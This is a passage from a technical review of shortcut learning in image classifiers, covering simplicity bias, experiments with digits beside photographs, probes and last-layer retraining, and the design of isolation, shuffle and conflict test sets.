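| Both objects | −8 | 8 | 100% |
| Edge object alone | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Central object alone | −4 | 8 | 100% |

This is the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues reported. But the control changes both the position cue and the number of pixels that distinguish the edge objects, so it would not be clear which mattered.

A further problem is that a convolutional network might pass the test at the centre without having used the central objects during training. Those objects are also a rectangle and a round object, so the network could apply the difference it had learned at the edge. Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, found that learning does transfer from the edge to the centre. They trained convolutional networks to find and classify handwritten digits that always appeared near the edge of the image. When they moved the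 digits to the centre, the average loss rose only about 1.9 times. For networks trained on digits at the centre, the loss was more than 16,000 times higher when the digits were at the edge.

Different edge shapes would solve both problems. Class 0 could have a ring at the top left, and class 1 a smaller disc in the same place that would fit inside the ring's hole. The two share no pixels, so with suitable sizes they can still differ in 28 pixels or more. Learning to tell a ring from a disc is also unlikely to help a network much in telling a rectangle from a round object. If networks trained on these images still failed on the central objects, position could not be the reason.

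## A digit beside a photograph: the simpler object wins

A network can favour one object over another even when their positions don't help it tell the classes apart. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images with a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits, in the top half and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 in the bottom half. One class has a zero above a car and the other has a one above a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class.

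This study is much larger than the two-object experiment, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The handwriting and the vehicles also vary within each class. All four convolutional networks the researchers trained reached 100% accuracy by using the digit and ignoring the photograph.

The photographs were not too hard to learn. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when the researchers trained it on the photographs alone. But a network that used only the photographs would still get about one image in 22 wrong, so the two halves were not quite equally useful, and one could argue that the networks simply relied on the better cue. Shah and colleagues answer that objection with synthetic data, described below.

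### Shuffling one half at a time

Shah and colleagues used a shuffle test to find out which half of the image the networks relied on. They kept the photograph and label of each test image but replaced the digit with one drawn at random, which matches the label about half the time. A network that uses only the digit should then score 50%, while one that ignores the digit should score the same as before. They then kept the digits and shuffled the photographs.

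They measured accuracy and AUC, but their AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, a different quantity from the AUC in the pneumonia study. To compute it, one ranks the test images by their score for one class and moves a threshold down the ranking. Precision is the share of images above the threshold that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's images above the threshold. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one if the classes are equally large.

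AUC can reveal a weak reliance that accuracy misses. Suppose a network computes $3D + 0.5P + 0.8$, where the digit $D$ and the photograph $P$ are each +1 for the truck class and −1 for the car class, and a positive output means "truck". These are its outputs after the digits have been shuffled:

| Photograph and label | Digit after shuffling | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | one | 4.3 | yes |
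| Car | one | 3.3 | no |
| Truck | zero | −1.7 | no |
| Car | zero | −2.7 | yes |

With the digits shuffled, the network still ranks trucks above cars for either digit, and the AUC is about 0.8. Accuracy is 50%, as it would be if the network ignored the photograph. The constant 0.8 in the formula doesn't affect the ranking, so it can't hide reliance here as it could in the two-object experiment. Shuffling the photographs instead would leave both accuracy and AUC perfect, even though this network uses the photographs. The results with shuffled digits are therefore better evidence that a network ignores the photograph.

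Shah and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Network | Original test images | Photographs shuffled | Digits shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The results were almost the same with other pairs of digits or vehicles, and no AUC with shuffled digits exceeded 0.54. The values slightly above 0.50 could reflect a slight influence from the photograph. A real network's response to the digit also varies with the handwriting, which could hide a very small effect.

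Shuffling the photographs left the distribution of logits essentially unchanged, which is stronger evidence that the network ignores the photographs than an unchanged accuracy score. The researchers also computed a single small alteration that made DenseNet121 fail when added to the test images, and 99.3% of it was on the digit.

### One simple feature and 249 complex ones

Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a feature as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. Their simplest synthetic feature is a number between −1 and −0.1 for one class and between 0.1 and 1 for the other, so a single cut separates them. In a 5-slab feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so separating them takes four cuts, while a 7-slab feature takes six.

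The digits are close to the simplest case. A one usually has ink in the middle and a zero usually doesn't, so a weighted sum of pixels separates them well. Separating cars from trucks takes a more complicated boundary, but nobody has counted its pieces, so the definition applies to the photographs only by analogy.

In the basic synthetic dataset, each example had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The researchers trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on it. Shuffling all 49 slab features left the AUC at 1.00, but shuffling the linear feature reduced it to between 0.49 and 0.51. When the researchers removed the linear feature before training, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. Even with 249 complex features and one simple one, a fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units relied only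 on the simple feature.

Networks also relied on the simple feature when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the 49 seven-slab features could give 100%. The researchers trained six fully connected networks and chose the best of 180 training settings for each. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, but about 50% when the researchers shuffled the linear feature. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong instead of learning a slab feature.

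Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the amount of regularisation made no difference. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of separately trained networks, helped only when the features were equally simple. On data with only 5-slab features, different networks learned different slabs, and combining ten of them improved accuracy by about 20%. On data with 7-slab features and a linear feature that was right at most 75% of the time, every network relied on the linear feature and made the same mistakes, so the ensemble stayed at 75%. The researchers did not test ensembles on the digits and photographs.

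They did test adversarial training there, which trains a network on images altered slightly to fool it. This raised accuracy on such images from about zero to between 98% and 99%. According to the paper's text, the networks still ignored the photograph. Its table shows about 50% accuracy with the photographs shuffled, which would mean the networks relied on them, but the column is probably mislabelled and shows the results with the digits shuffled.

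Teaching the network the complex cue first was one intervention that had some effect. The researchers took a network that already classified by 7-slab features and continued training it on data that also had a linear feature, and it came to use both. But when they mixed random weights into its starting weights and the random share was at least half, it ended up using only the linear feature.

### Why the easy cue stays ahead

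The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines simplicity bias as the tendency of networks to learn simpler cues first. The order matters because the training signal shrinks as the network improves. Let the margin $m$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. The cross-entropy loss and the size of its gradient with respect to the margin are

$$L = \ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \left|\frac{dL}{dm}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

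| Margin | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Suppose the margin is the sum of a contribution from the digit and one from the photograph, and each training step raises a contribution by 0.1 times the gradient. At a margin of 0, the photograph's contribution would grow by 0.05 per step and, at that rate, reach 1 in 20 steps. If the digit had already brought the margin to 5, the photograph's contribution would grow by only 0.00067 per step. At that rate it would reach 1 in about 1,500 steps, but in practice it would take longer because the gradient would keep shrinking.

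In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) gives the same explanation for networks that recognise cows by the grass behind them, and credits it to Pezeshki and colleagues (2021).

However, the shrinking gradient slows the learning of both cues. This slowdown explains why a cue that starts late stays behind, but not why it starts late.

A theorem by Shah and colleagues gives a reason for the late start. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many noise features. The linear feature is −1 in one class and +1 in the other, so the training examples consistently push its weights in a useful direction. The slab feature is 0 in one class and either −1 or +1, with equal probability, in the other. Its average is 0 in both classes, so at first it doesn't help to raise or lower its weight.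 To use it, the network needs some hidden units that respond to −1 and others that respond to +1.

The theorem shows that once the network has learned the task, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of at least roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. The slab weights have barely moved from their random starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, whose gradient stays constant until the margin reaches 1 and is then zero. In this case, the slab feature gets almost no useful training signal from the start, rather than losing it gradually, and training ends once the network has learned the linear feature.

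Something similar may happen with the photographs. Cars and trucks come in many colours and against many backgrounds, so few individual pixels correlate consistently with the label, whereas the middle pixels of a zero and a one differ nearly every time.

An earlier experiment fits this account. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that a network relied more on a low-level visual cue than on a set of symbols when both were equally present. Networks trained on the symbols alone needed by far the most passes through the data. The paper suggests that networks rely on the cue they can learn in fewer passes.

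### What else predicts the winner

Digits and photographs differ in many ways, so it is hard to know which difference matters. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared cues that belong to a single object. Their images show simple shapes on a black background, and in the training set colour, shape, size and orientation each identified the class equally well. The test images combined these properties freely. If a small blue triangle has the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, the network's answer shows which cue it followed.

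A fully connected network, a convolutional ResNet20 and a vision transformer all relied far more on colour than on any other cue. When the researchers scored the answers by colour, accuracy was near 100%. For the fully connected network and the transformer, scoring by any other cue gave 33.3%, which is chance for three classes. ResNet20 also relied somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in that order. These preferences varied little over ten random starts. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied mainly on size.

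In the same test on photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age. But none of these cues fully explained the networks' accuracy on images where all three agreed, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preferences by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a cue. They argue that far more settings of a network's weights implement simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to find a simple rule. Their complexity estimates correlated well with the observed preferences. Kolmogorov complexity is a broader measure of simplicity than the number of linear pieces, but it can only be estimated.

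Hermann and colleagues found that networks prefer features that are easy to extract. They call this ease a cue's availability and distinguish it from how predictive the cue is. The digit and the photograph are equally predictive by construction, but the digit is more available. The distinction also applies to the synthetic data, where networks relied on a linear feature with 95% accuracy over slabs that were perfectly predictive.

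There is a risk of circularity here. If the only evidence that a cue is available is that networks learn it, availability explains nothing. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measure it through the neural tangent kernel, which records how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. The kernel's eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training images, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that sets how fast the network learns it. For a very wide network trained with squared error, the share of the error left along a pattern after time $t$ is

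$$e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $\eta t = 3$, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1 has 5% of its error left, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.1 has 74%.

A cue is highly available by this measure if labelling the images by that cue gives a pattern close to the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Lim and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner. The patch became more available as they enlarged it from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels. This supports the earlier suggestion that the number of differing pixels affects which object a network learns to use.

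Their theory also explains why a shortcut can keep its influence after training. They consider a linear network and images that form clusters, with most images in clusters that carry the shortcut. If the cluster centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, and all clusters have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the final weight for a cluster that holds a share $\pi$ of the images has the size

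$$w = \frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

With a variance of 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the images gets a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% gets 0.024, a ratio of 13 to 1. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71, and with no variance they are equal. So the shortcut's lasting advantage depends on the images within a cluster differing from each other.

Lim and colleagues show that this advantage can persist even with a penalty that keeps margins small, so a preference for wide margins cannot be the only cause of shortcuts. But their theory is about shortcuts that appear in most training images and are missing or misleading in the rest. It doesn't directly explain the result with digits and photographs, where every training image had both cues.

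### Not represented, or represented but not used

A shuffle test shows whether the photograph affects a network's output, but not what happens to it inside the network. The last layer computes a weighted sum of internal values called features. If no weighted sum of these features can separate cars from trucks, the features do not represent the photograph in a form the last layer could use. If some features do separate them but the last layer gives those features no weight, the network represents the photograph without using it.

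In both cases, changing the photograph does not change the output, so a faithful attribution map of the output would not highlight the photograph. The difference matters for repairing the network, because new weights in the last layer can help only if the earlier layers extract the photograph's features.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for such features. They placed a zero or a one above a second image, which was a digit (seven or nine), a piece of clothing (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck). The second image always matched the label, while the top digit matched it in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images. When the top digit matched in 100% of them, ResNet-20 scored 0% on the worst group of test images, in which the top digit did not match the label.

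One way to test whether the network has learned features of the second image is to black out the digit, but Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a black square can itself bias the prediction. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so the network may treat an empty top half as evidence for a one. The researchers therefore trained a new linear classifier, often called a probe, on the features from the last convolutional layer, using images in which the top digit no longer predicted the label.

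Even when the top digit had matched the label in every training image, the probe was highly accurate for the sevens and nines and for the clothes. For cars and trucks, Kirichenko and colleagues claim high accuracy only when the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images. Their claim leaves out the combination Shah and colleagues used, which was cars and trucks with a 100% match. Kirichenko and colleagues still maintain that networks represent some information about the second image even in the hardest cases.

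A few exceptions were enough for the networks to learn the second image well. With a match of 99%, only one training image in a hundred had a misleading digit. In the 2019 experiment with symbols, a network also began to use the symbols once some of the low-level cues were false. But Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the 7-slab features even though the linear feature was wrong for 5% of examples. Exceptions seem to help only if the network can learn the second cue more easily than it can memorise the exceptions.

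Kirichenko and colleagues adapted the probe to repair networks. They keep a trained network's earlier layers and retrain only the last one, on a small set of images in which the shortcut does not predict the label. The retrained layer then relies more on features that still do. They report that this matched or outperformed the leading methods of the time on standard benchmarks for spurious correlations, with much less computation.

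Their clearest example of unused knowledge is a network that sorted land birds from water birds. In training, every bird appeared on its usual background. When tested on all combinations of bird and background, the network scored 38.4% on the worst combination. On birds against plain grey, it scored 94% on the worse of the two classes, almost as high as a network trained on birds without backgrounds. However, the first network had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so it may have learned much about birds before it was trained on this dataset.

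Yunis trained a small fully connected network on the same digits and photographs in up to 50 rounds, each starting from new random weights. After each round, he identified the three most important directions in each weight matrix except the last and prevented later rounds from using them. In early rounds, the network misclassified nearly all images when each was given the other class's digit, while swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 70% of images.

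These rounds show that the same architecture, trained on the same images, can learn to use the photographs once the easier directions are blocked. They don't show that the first network already represented the photographs, because each round trained a new network. Yunis tested for that separately by training a probe on the combined middle layers of five early-round networks. The probe told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Yunis thinks this figure is probably too high, because the probe was nearly as large as the original network and could have learned part of the task. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a network represents the photograph without using it when the digit beside it always predicts the label.

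## Test sets that separate, shuffle or oppose the cues

A conflict test is a test set in which two cues indicate different labels, so the output shows which cue the network follows. The two-object experiment used an isolation test, and the study of digits and photographs used a shuffle test. The three designs give different information about the same network, and each can mislead in a different way.

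### A coloured line in the corner

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, used a conflict test to study a cue that appears in only some of the training images. For each of the 45 possible pairs of classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, they drew a horizontal line, three pixels long, in the upper left corner of 30% of the training images, red for one class and blue for the other. They meant it to resemble a marker in the corner of an X-ray. They trained each type of network ten times on each pair.

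They then made three versions of the test photographs. In the congruent set, every photograph had the line that belonged to its class. The neutral set had no lines. In the incongruent set, which is the conflict test, every photograph had the line of the opposite class. After ordinary training, ResNet-56, a deep convolutional network, had very high accuracy on the congruent set and low accuracy on the incongruent set. The researchers report the accuracies only in a plot, so exact figures aren't available.

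The line affected the network's decisions even though the network had to learn something about the objects to classify the 70% of training images without a line, and could have used the same knowledge for the rest. Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal this problem. Suppose two networks both classify 95% of unmarked photographs correctly, but one ignores the line and the other follows it whenever it is present.

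| Test images | Ignores the line | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-back images, 30% with the correct line | 95% | 96.5% |
| Congruent | 95% | 100% |
| Neutral | 95% | 95% |
| Incongruent | 95% | 0% |

The network with the shortcut looks slightly better on the ordinary held-back images. If the lines disappeared after the network went into use, its accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points, and probably nobody would notice. It would fail badly only if the lines began to appear on the wrong class, for example because a hospital changed the markers on its scans.

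Images without a line also give training no reason to reduce the network's reliance on the line. Suppose the object and the line make separate contributions to the margin between the two logits, and that their errors are independent. If a cue is right 95% of the time, its ideal contribution is

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9$$

The contribution of a cue that is never wrong has no upper limit. Each training step on an image with a line increases the line's contribution a little, and no image reduces it.

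A few training images that break the link between a cue and the class can greatly reduce a network's reliance on that cue. In *DiagViB-6*, Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise the shapes of three digits, each always shown in its own hue. On new pairings of shape and hue, its accuracy was 0%, compared with 33% for guessing, so it was relying on hue. When 5% of the training images broke the pairing, accuracy on the mismatched pairings rose to 98%. When the network had to recognise texture, the hardest property to learn, even 20% of exceptions did not fully stop it from relying on the other cue. This fits the earlier finding that exceptions help only if the network can learn the second cue easily enough.

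Dagaev and colleagues also made their networks rely less on the line. They first trained a very small network that could learn the line but not much about the objects. They then weighted each training image by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the small network gave to the correct class, so images with a line counted for less. ResNet-56 trained with these weights scored about equally well on all three test sets. This is a useful check on the conflict test, because it shows that a wrong line doesn't make a photograph harder to classify for a network that doesn't depend on the line.

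This worked only with a small network. The small network's weights were 91.5% accurate at distinguishing images with a line from those without. Weights from a full-sized network were only 70.0% accurate, the same as assuming that no image had a line.

### Four shapes and four textures

Park, Lee and colleagues used conflict tests to study the order in which a network receives its training data in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (June 2026). Their simplest images combine one of four shapes with one of four textures, and the network has to name the shape. The researchers control how often the texture matches the shape's class in training.

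Results on the conflict images include two figures, the share of answers that match the shape and the share that match the texture. The second is needed because a low shape share could also come from random guessing. A network that guessed at random among four classes would match each cue 25% of the time.

| Network and training | Accuracy when cues match | Conflict: follows shape | Conflict: follows texture |
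|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ordinary training | 89.4% | 5.6% | 87.9% |
| Small convolutional network, random textures first | 87.7% | 81.2% | 10.2% |
| Small transformer, ordinary training | 100% | 3.8% | 93.7% |

With ordinary training, both networks clearly relied on texture. The convolutional network whose training started with random textures had almost the same accuracy on matching images but followed the shape in most conflict images. So the architecture could use shape, and the difference came from the training data.

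Park and colleagues report that a different curriculum raised the share of the transformer's answers that followed the shape from 3.8% to 64.3%. The curriculum started with a mixture of images reduced to their structure, such as silhouettes and edges.

Reducing the quality of the early images was much less effective. In a later experiment, the researchers laid a texture over CIFAR-10 photographs. Some networks trained on degraded images in which the texture always matched the class. When the texture and object then indicated different classes, these networks never chose the object's class. The textures had still predicted the label during training, so the networks could fit the labels without learning anything else.

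### Does the order of training matter?

The result with random textures doesn't separate the effect of training order from the effect of the images themselves. That network had been trained on many images in which shape and texture disagreed, so the conflict images were closer to its training data. A cleaner comparison would train two networks on exactly the same images, one with the random textures first and the other with all the images mixed together. If both then followed the shape, the important factor would be the presence of images in which shape and texture disagreed, not when they appeared in training. The paper lists a control for the training schedule, but its text doesn't report the result.

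Their CIFAR-10 experiment shows how long an early advantage lasts. The researchers first trained networks with textures that matched the class only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. They then continued training on images in which the texture was a strong cue. These are the averages for a small convolutional network and ResNet18:

| Further training with predictive textures | Conflict: follows object | Conflict: follows texture |
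|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 1 pass through the images | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 48 passes | 0.0% | 100% |

A single pass removed most of the benefit. In this experiment, later training affected the networks more than earlier training. Shah and colleagues got a more lasting effect by teaching a network the complex cue first, since it came to use both cues, but their data were numbers, not images. Park and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep the cue unreliable throughout training and can't rely on an early phase of random textures to protect the network later.

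Evidence of replication is limited. Park and colleagues found the same general pattern with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using several random starts, but the same group ran all of these repetitions and reported them in a preprint. They plan to deposit the complete code and raw results once a journal accepts the paper. Experiments by Eulig and colleagues independently support the claim that breaking a correlation reduces reliance on it, but didn't vary the order of the training images.

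### Familiar backgrounds and new ones

When a network does badly on altered images, the alteration may have removed a cue it relied on, or the images may be unlike its training images. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses a design that separates these explanations better than most. Each image shows the black silhouette of a handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each of the ten digits has its own small set of photographs, so the background alone identifies the digit in training.

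One test set keeps the familiar photographs but assigns them to different digits. Another uses photographs that were never in the training set. With four photographs per digit, a small convolutional network called LeNet had these accuracies, averaged over 20 runs:

| Test images | One network | Eight networks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar backgrounds, reassigned | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| New backgrounds | 45.7% | 67.6% |

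The network did worse with familiar backgrounds than with unfamiliar ones, so novelty can't be the main reason for the first result. The network had learned to associate the familiar photographs with particular digits, and they led it to the wrong answer.

The result for new backgrounds is harder to interpret. The network got more than half of these images wrong, even though the background photographs weren't paired with any digit in training. The backgrounds may have made the digits harder to recognise, the network may have learned too little about the digits, or a new photograph may have resembled one from the training set.

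Averaging the probabilities from several networks improved results by 22 points with new backgrounds but by less than 5 with familiar ones. Averaging corrects errors mainly when the networks disagree, so this suggests that they reacted to new backgrounds in different ways but had mostly learned the same wrong associations for familiar ones. Hidayat doesn't discuss the result in these terms.

Hidayat also measured how often the answer matched the digit that the background belonged to, which he calls the background-follow rate. With eight photographs per digit, a single network was right 71.3% of the time and followed the background 26.9% of the time. For eight networks combined, the figures were 88.4% and 16.3%.

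The last two figures add up to 104.7%, so some images must have had a background that belonged to the correct digit, although the thesis describes the backgrounds as systematically misleading. If backgrounds were reassigned at random, a tenth of them would still match. A network that ignored the background and got every digit right would then have a follow rate of 10%, so 16.3% may reflect only slight reliance on the background. The follow rate also misses cases where the network uses the background but does not choose the background's digit.

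Hidayat also trained a separate LeNet on digits without backgrounds, and it reached about 94% on such images. This shows that LeNet can learn the digits from their silhouettes. Finding out what the original network had learned about the digits would require an isolation test, in which that same network is shown a digit on a plain background.

Accuracy on reassigned backgrounds depended heavily on the number of photographs and the choice of network. With 32 or more photographs per digit, LeNet was over 91% accurate, presumably because memorising that many photographs was harder than learning the digits. With eight per digit, LeNet scored 71.3%, while two larger networks scored 13.0% and 26.6%. Hidayat suggests that larger networks can memorise more backgrounds, but the larger of these two scored higher, so size can't be the whole explanation.

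Most of the LeNet results come from training with squared error, and accuracy with eight photographs per digit was 33 points lower with the more common cross-entropy. All the networks trained at the same high learning rate. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Barsbey, 2025) found that higher learning rates tended to make networks less dependent on a planted cue, but Suhail and colleagues found the opposite with their white square. The effect probably depends on the cue, and a different learning rate might have changed Hidayat's results considerably.

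### How each test can mislead

| Test | What it changes | Result that shows reliance | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Removes all the objects except one | The network classifies the remaining object correctly in every class | Missing objects make the image unfamiliar, and a preference for one class can hide a weak cue |
| Shuffle | Reassigns one cue at random | Accuracy or AUC falls | The score is an average over images, so it can hide strong reliance in a few of them |
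| Conflict | Gives one cue the value of a different class in every image | The answer matches the class of the changed cue | It shows which cue wins, but the losing cue may still have influence |

Removing a cue also makes images look unfamiliar, which can itself lower accuracy. The journal version of *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2023) reports a test with handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label. A network trained on these digits scored 99.9% on coloured digits but 38.4% on ordinary ones. A network trained on ordinary digits scored 96.9% on coloured ones, so unfamiliar colouring doesn't have to cause a large drop. But this control tests the effect of adding colour rather than removing it, so some of the first network's errors could still come from the unfamiliar look of digits without their usual colours.

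Park and colleagues also tried to leave only the texture, by blurring the photograph and mixing 10% of it with 90% texture. They tested simple classifiers trained on seven fixed image representations, most of them from networks trained earlier on other data. When the texture had always matched the class in training, these classifiers chose the texture's class in 85.5% of conflict images but in only 83.7% of the images that contained almost nothing but texture. One would expect the second figure to be higher, because the photograph was almost gone. The difference is small, and probably arose because the images no longer resembled the training set.

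A shuffle test avoids missing objects, but its average can be hard to interpret. If there are $K$ equally common classes, a random replacement matches the label in one case out of $K$. The expected accuracy after shuffling is therefore

$$\text{shuffled} = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{matched} + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\text{conflict}$$

The small convolutional network followed the texture in nearly 90% of the conflict images. When the textures are shuffled, its accuracy on the four shapes is about 27%, which is close to chance, so that figure alone would not show whether the network was following the texture or guessing.

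The average is even less informative when a cue is rare. If 30% of the photographs in a test set had a coloured line and someone shuffled the lines, only 15% of the photographs would end up with the wrong line, so even a network that always followed the line would lose just 15 points.

Conflict tests make strong reliance on one cue easy to see, but they can make the weaker cue look irrelevant. A network that gives texture a weight of 3 and shape a weight of 2.9 would produce the same answers to conflict images as one that gives shape no weight. For example, the classifiers that Park and colleagues trained on fixed features identified the object in only 11.4% of conflict images, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. When the researchers removed the texture, accuracy rose to 35.6%, which shows that the object did influence the answer but the texture usually outweighed it.

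The wrong answers in a conflict test can reveal some of this influence if there are more than two classes. In the same experiment, 14.5% of the answers did not follow the texture. If the object had no influence, those answers would have been spread evenly over the other nine classes, and only about 1.6% of all answers would have been the object's class, but the actual share was 11.4%.

### A minimal combination

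The best starting point is a crossed test set, which contains every combination of the two cues equally often. Four shapes and four textures give 16 kinds of image, and the two-object experiment gives four, the two training images and the two mismatched ones. The matching combinations measure ordinary accuracy, the mismatched ones form a conflict test, and the average over all combinations is what a shuffle test would give. One set of images can therefore largely replace three, and no object is missing from any image.

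The researchers should record the logits as well as the answers, and compare images that differ in only one cue. Let $f(s,t)$ be the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 0 for an image with shape $s$ and texture $t$. The effect of the shape when the texture is $t$ is

$$f(1,t) - f(0,t)$$

This comparison measures reliance directly, and any constant preference for one class cancels out. If the effect of changing the shape is large with one texture and close to zero with the other, the network uses the shape only with certain textures. Repeating the comparison on many images also shows whether a small average effect comes from slight reliance in every image or strong reliance in a few.

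A crossed set doesn't show what happens when the shortcut disappears, so a set with new, neutral values of that cue, such as Hidayat's new backgrounds, is worth adding. A low score on this set alone would be ambiguous, but the crossed set shows whether the network relies on the familiar values. If a cue is often absent from the training images, like the coloured line, the neutral images should leave it out, because the network has already seen images without it.

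It also helps to train a second network on images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. If that network can't classify images by the intended cue either, the shortcut may not be the reason the first network failed. Both networks need several training runs with different starting weights.

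## Photographs: moving the main object away from the centre

In the two-object experiment, the network relied on the edge of the image. Photographs usually have the opposite layout because people point the camera at the thing they want to show, so the centre is a useful cue for a network trained on photographs. Relying on the surroundings is more likely to cause errors when the main object is small or off to one side.

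In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured this centre bias in ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They used its bounding boxes, the rectangles people drew around the objects. Their centre score is 1 minus the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances between the middle of the box and the middle of the image, averaged over a class. Their size score is the share of the image that the box covers. Most classes were highly centred, the boxes covered about half the image on average, and objects rarely appeared in the corners. Volleyballs had the lowest centre score and balance beams the lowest size score.

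### Shrinking and moving the object

To vary size and position, the researchers removed each object and filled the hole with software-generated background. They resized the object's box to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide and pasted it into the centre or top right corner of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The background was either the object's own or one from a randomly chosen class. These combinations give 12 groups of images, which together form Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. The earlier dataset *SI-Score* (2021) also varied the size and location of pasted objects, but not whether the background suited the class.

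They tested five networks that others had already trained: ConvNeXt-Base, ResNet-50, CoAtNet, Hiera and MViTv2. ConvNeXt-Base did best in all 12 groups. It scored 85.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had these accuracies on the new images:

| Width of object | Share of image | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
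| 112 pixels | 25% | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 84 pixels | 14% | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 56 pixels | 6% | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

The other four networks scored between 1.3% and 6.8% on the smallest objects in the corner of another class's background.

Size mattered much more than position. Changing the background behind a central object cost ConvNeXt 12 points when the object was large and 39 when it was small. For objects in the corner, the losses were 16 and 35 points. Fatima and colleagues conclude that networks rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the centre, but their figures support the part about size better. With the two smaller sizes, none of the five networks lost more points from a change of background in the corner than at the centre. (Networks that are already close to zero have little left to lose, which hides some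 of the effect.)

The corner images also differ from the central ones in ways that make the effect of position hard to isolate. A small object in the corner is 84 pixels from the middle both horizontally and vertically, but a large one is only 56 pixels away in each direction. Moving any object to the corner uncovers the middle of the background.

A second version of the dataset gives better evidence that position matters. The researchers took strong backgrounds from ten classes that ConvNeXt often recognised with the object removed, such as bobsled, gondola and volleyball. They took objects from ten classes that it rarely recognised from the background, nine of them dog breeds. Because these objects' own backgrounds help little with recognition, those backgrounds are a nearly neutral control. Moving a large object to the corner lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by 3.4 points on the object's own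 background, but by 28.4 points on the strong backgrounds, from 45.4% to 17.0%. The other networks' accuracy changed by 7 points or less on the strong backgrounds, and CoAtNet's improved. ConvNeXt's accuracy may have fallen most because the researchers had used it to choose the backgrounds.

All these images are collages, but unedited photographs provide similar evidence. *Hard ImageNet* (2022) found that networks relied far more on the surroundings in 15 ImageNet classes than in a comparison dataset whose objects were larger and more central. The two datasets contain different classes, so size and position may not be the only causes. Across all of ImageNet, Fatima and colleagues found only a weak positive correlation between how small and off-centre a class's objects tend to be and how well ConvNeXt did with the object removed.

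For *ImageNet-X* (2023), people labelled the pose, size, lighting and other properties of every object in the ImageNet validation set. Mistakes were most associated with unusual texture, unusual subcategory and occlusion, so position is not the main cause of errors on ordinary photographs either.

### Does the network choose the background's class?

Moving or shrinking the main object sometimes changes the network's classification. ConvNeXt correctly classified a tench (a fish) at the centre of a zucchini background but output "zucchini" when the fish was away from the centre. It correctly classified a goldfish 112 pixels wide but output "sea lion", the class of the background, when the fish was 84 pixels wide.

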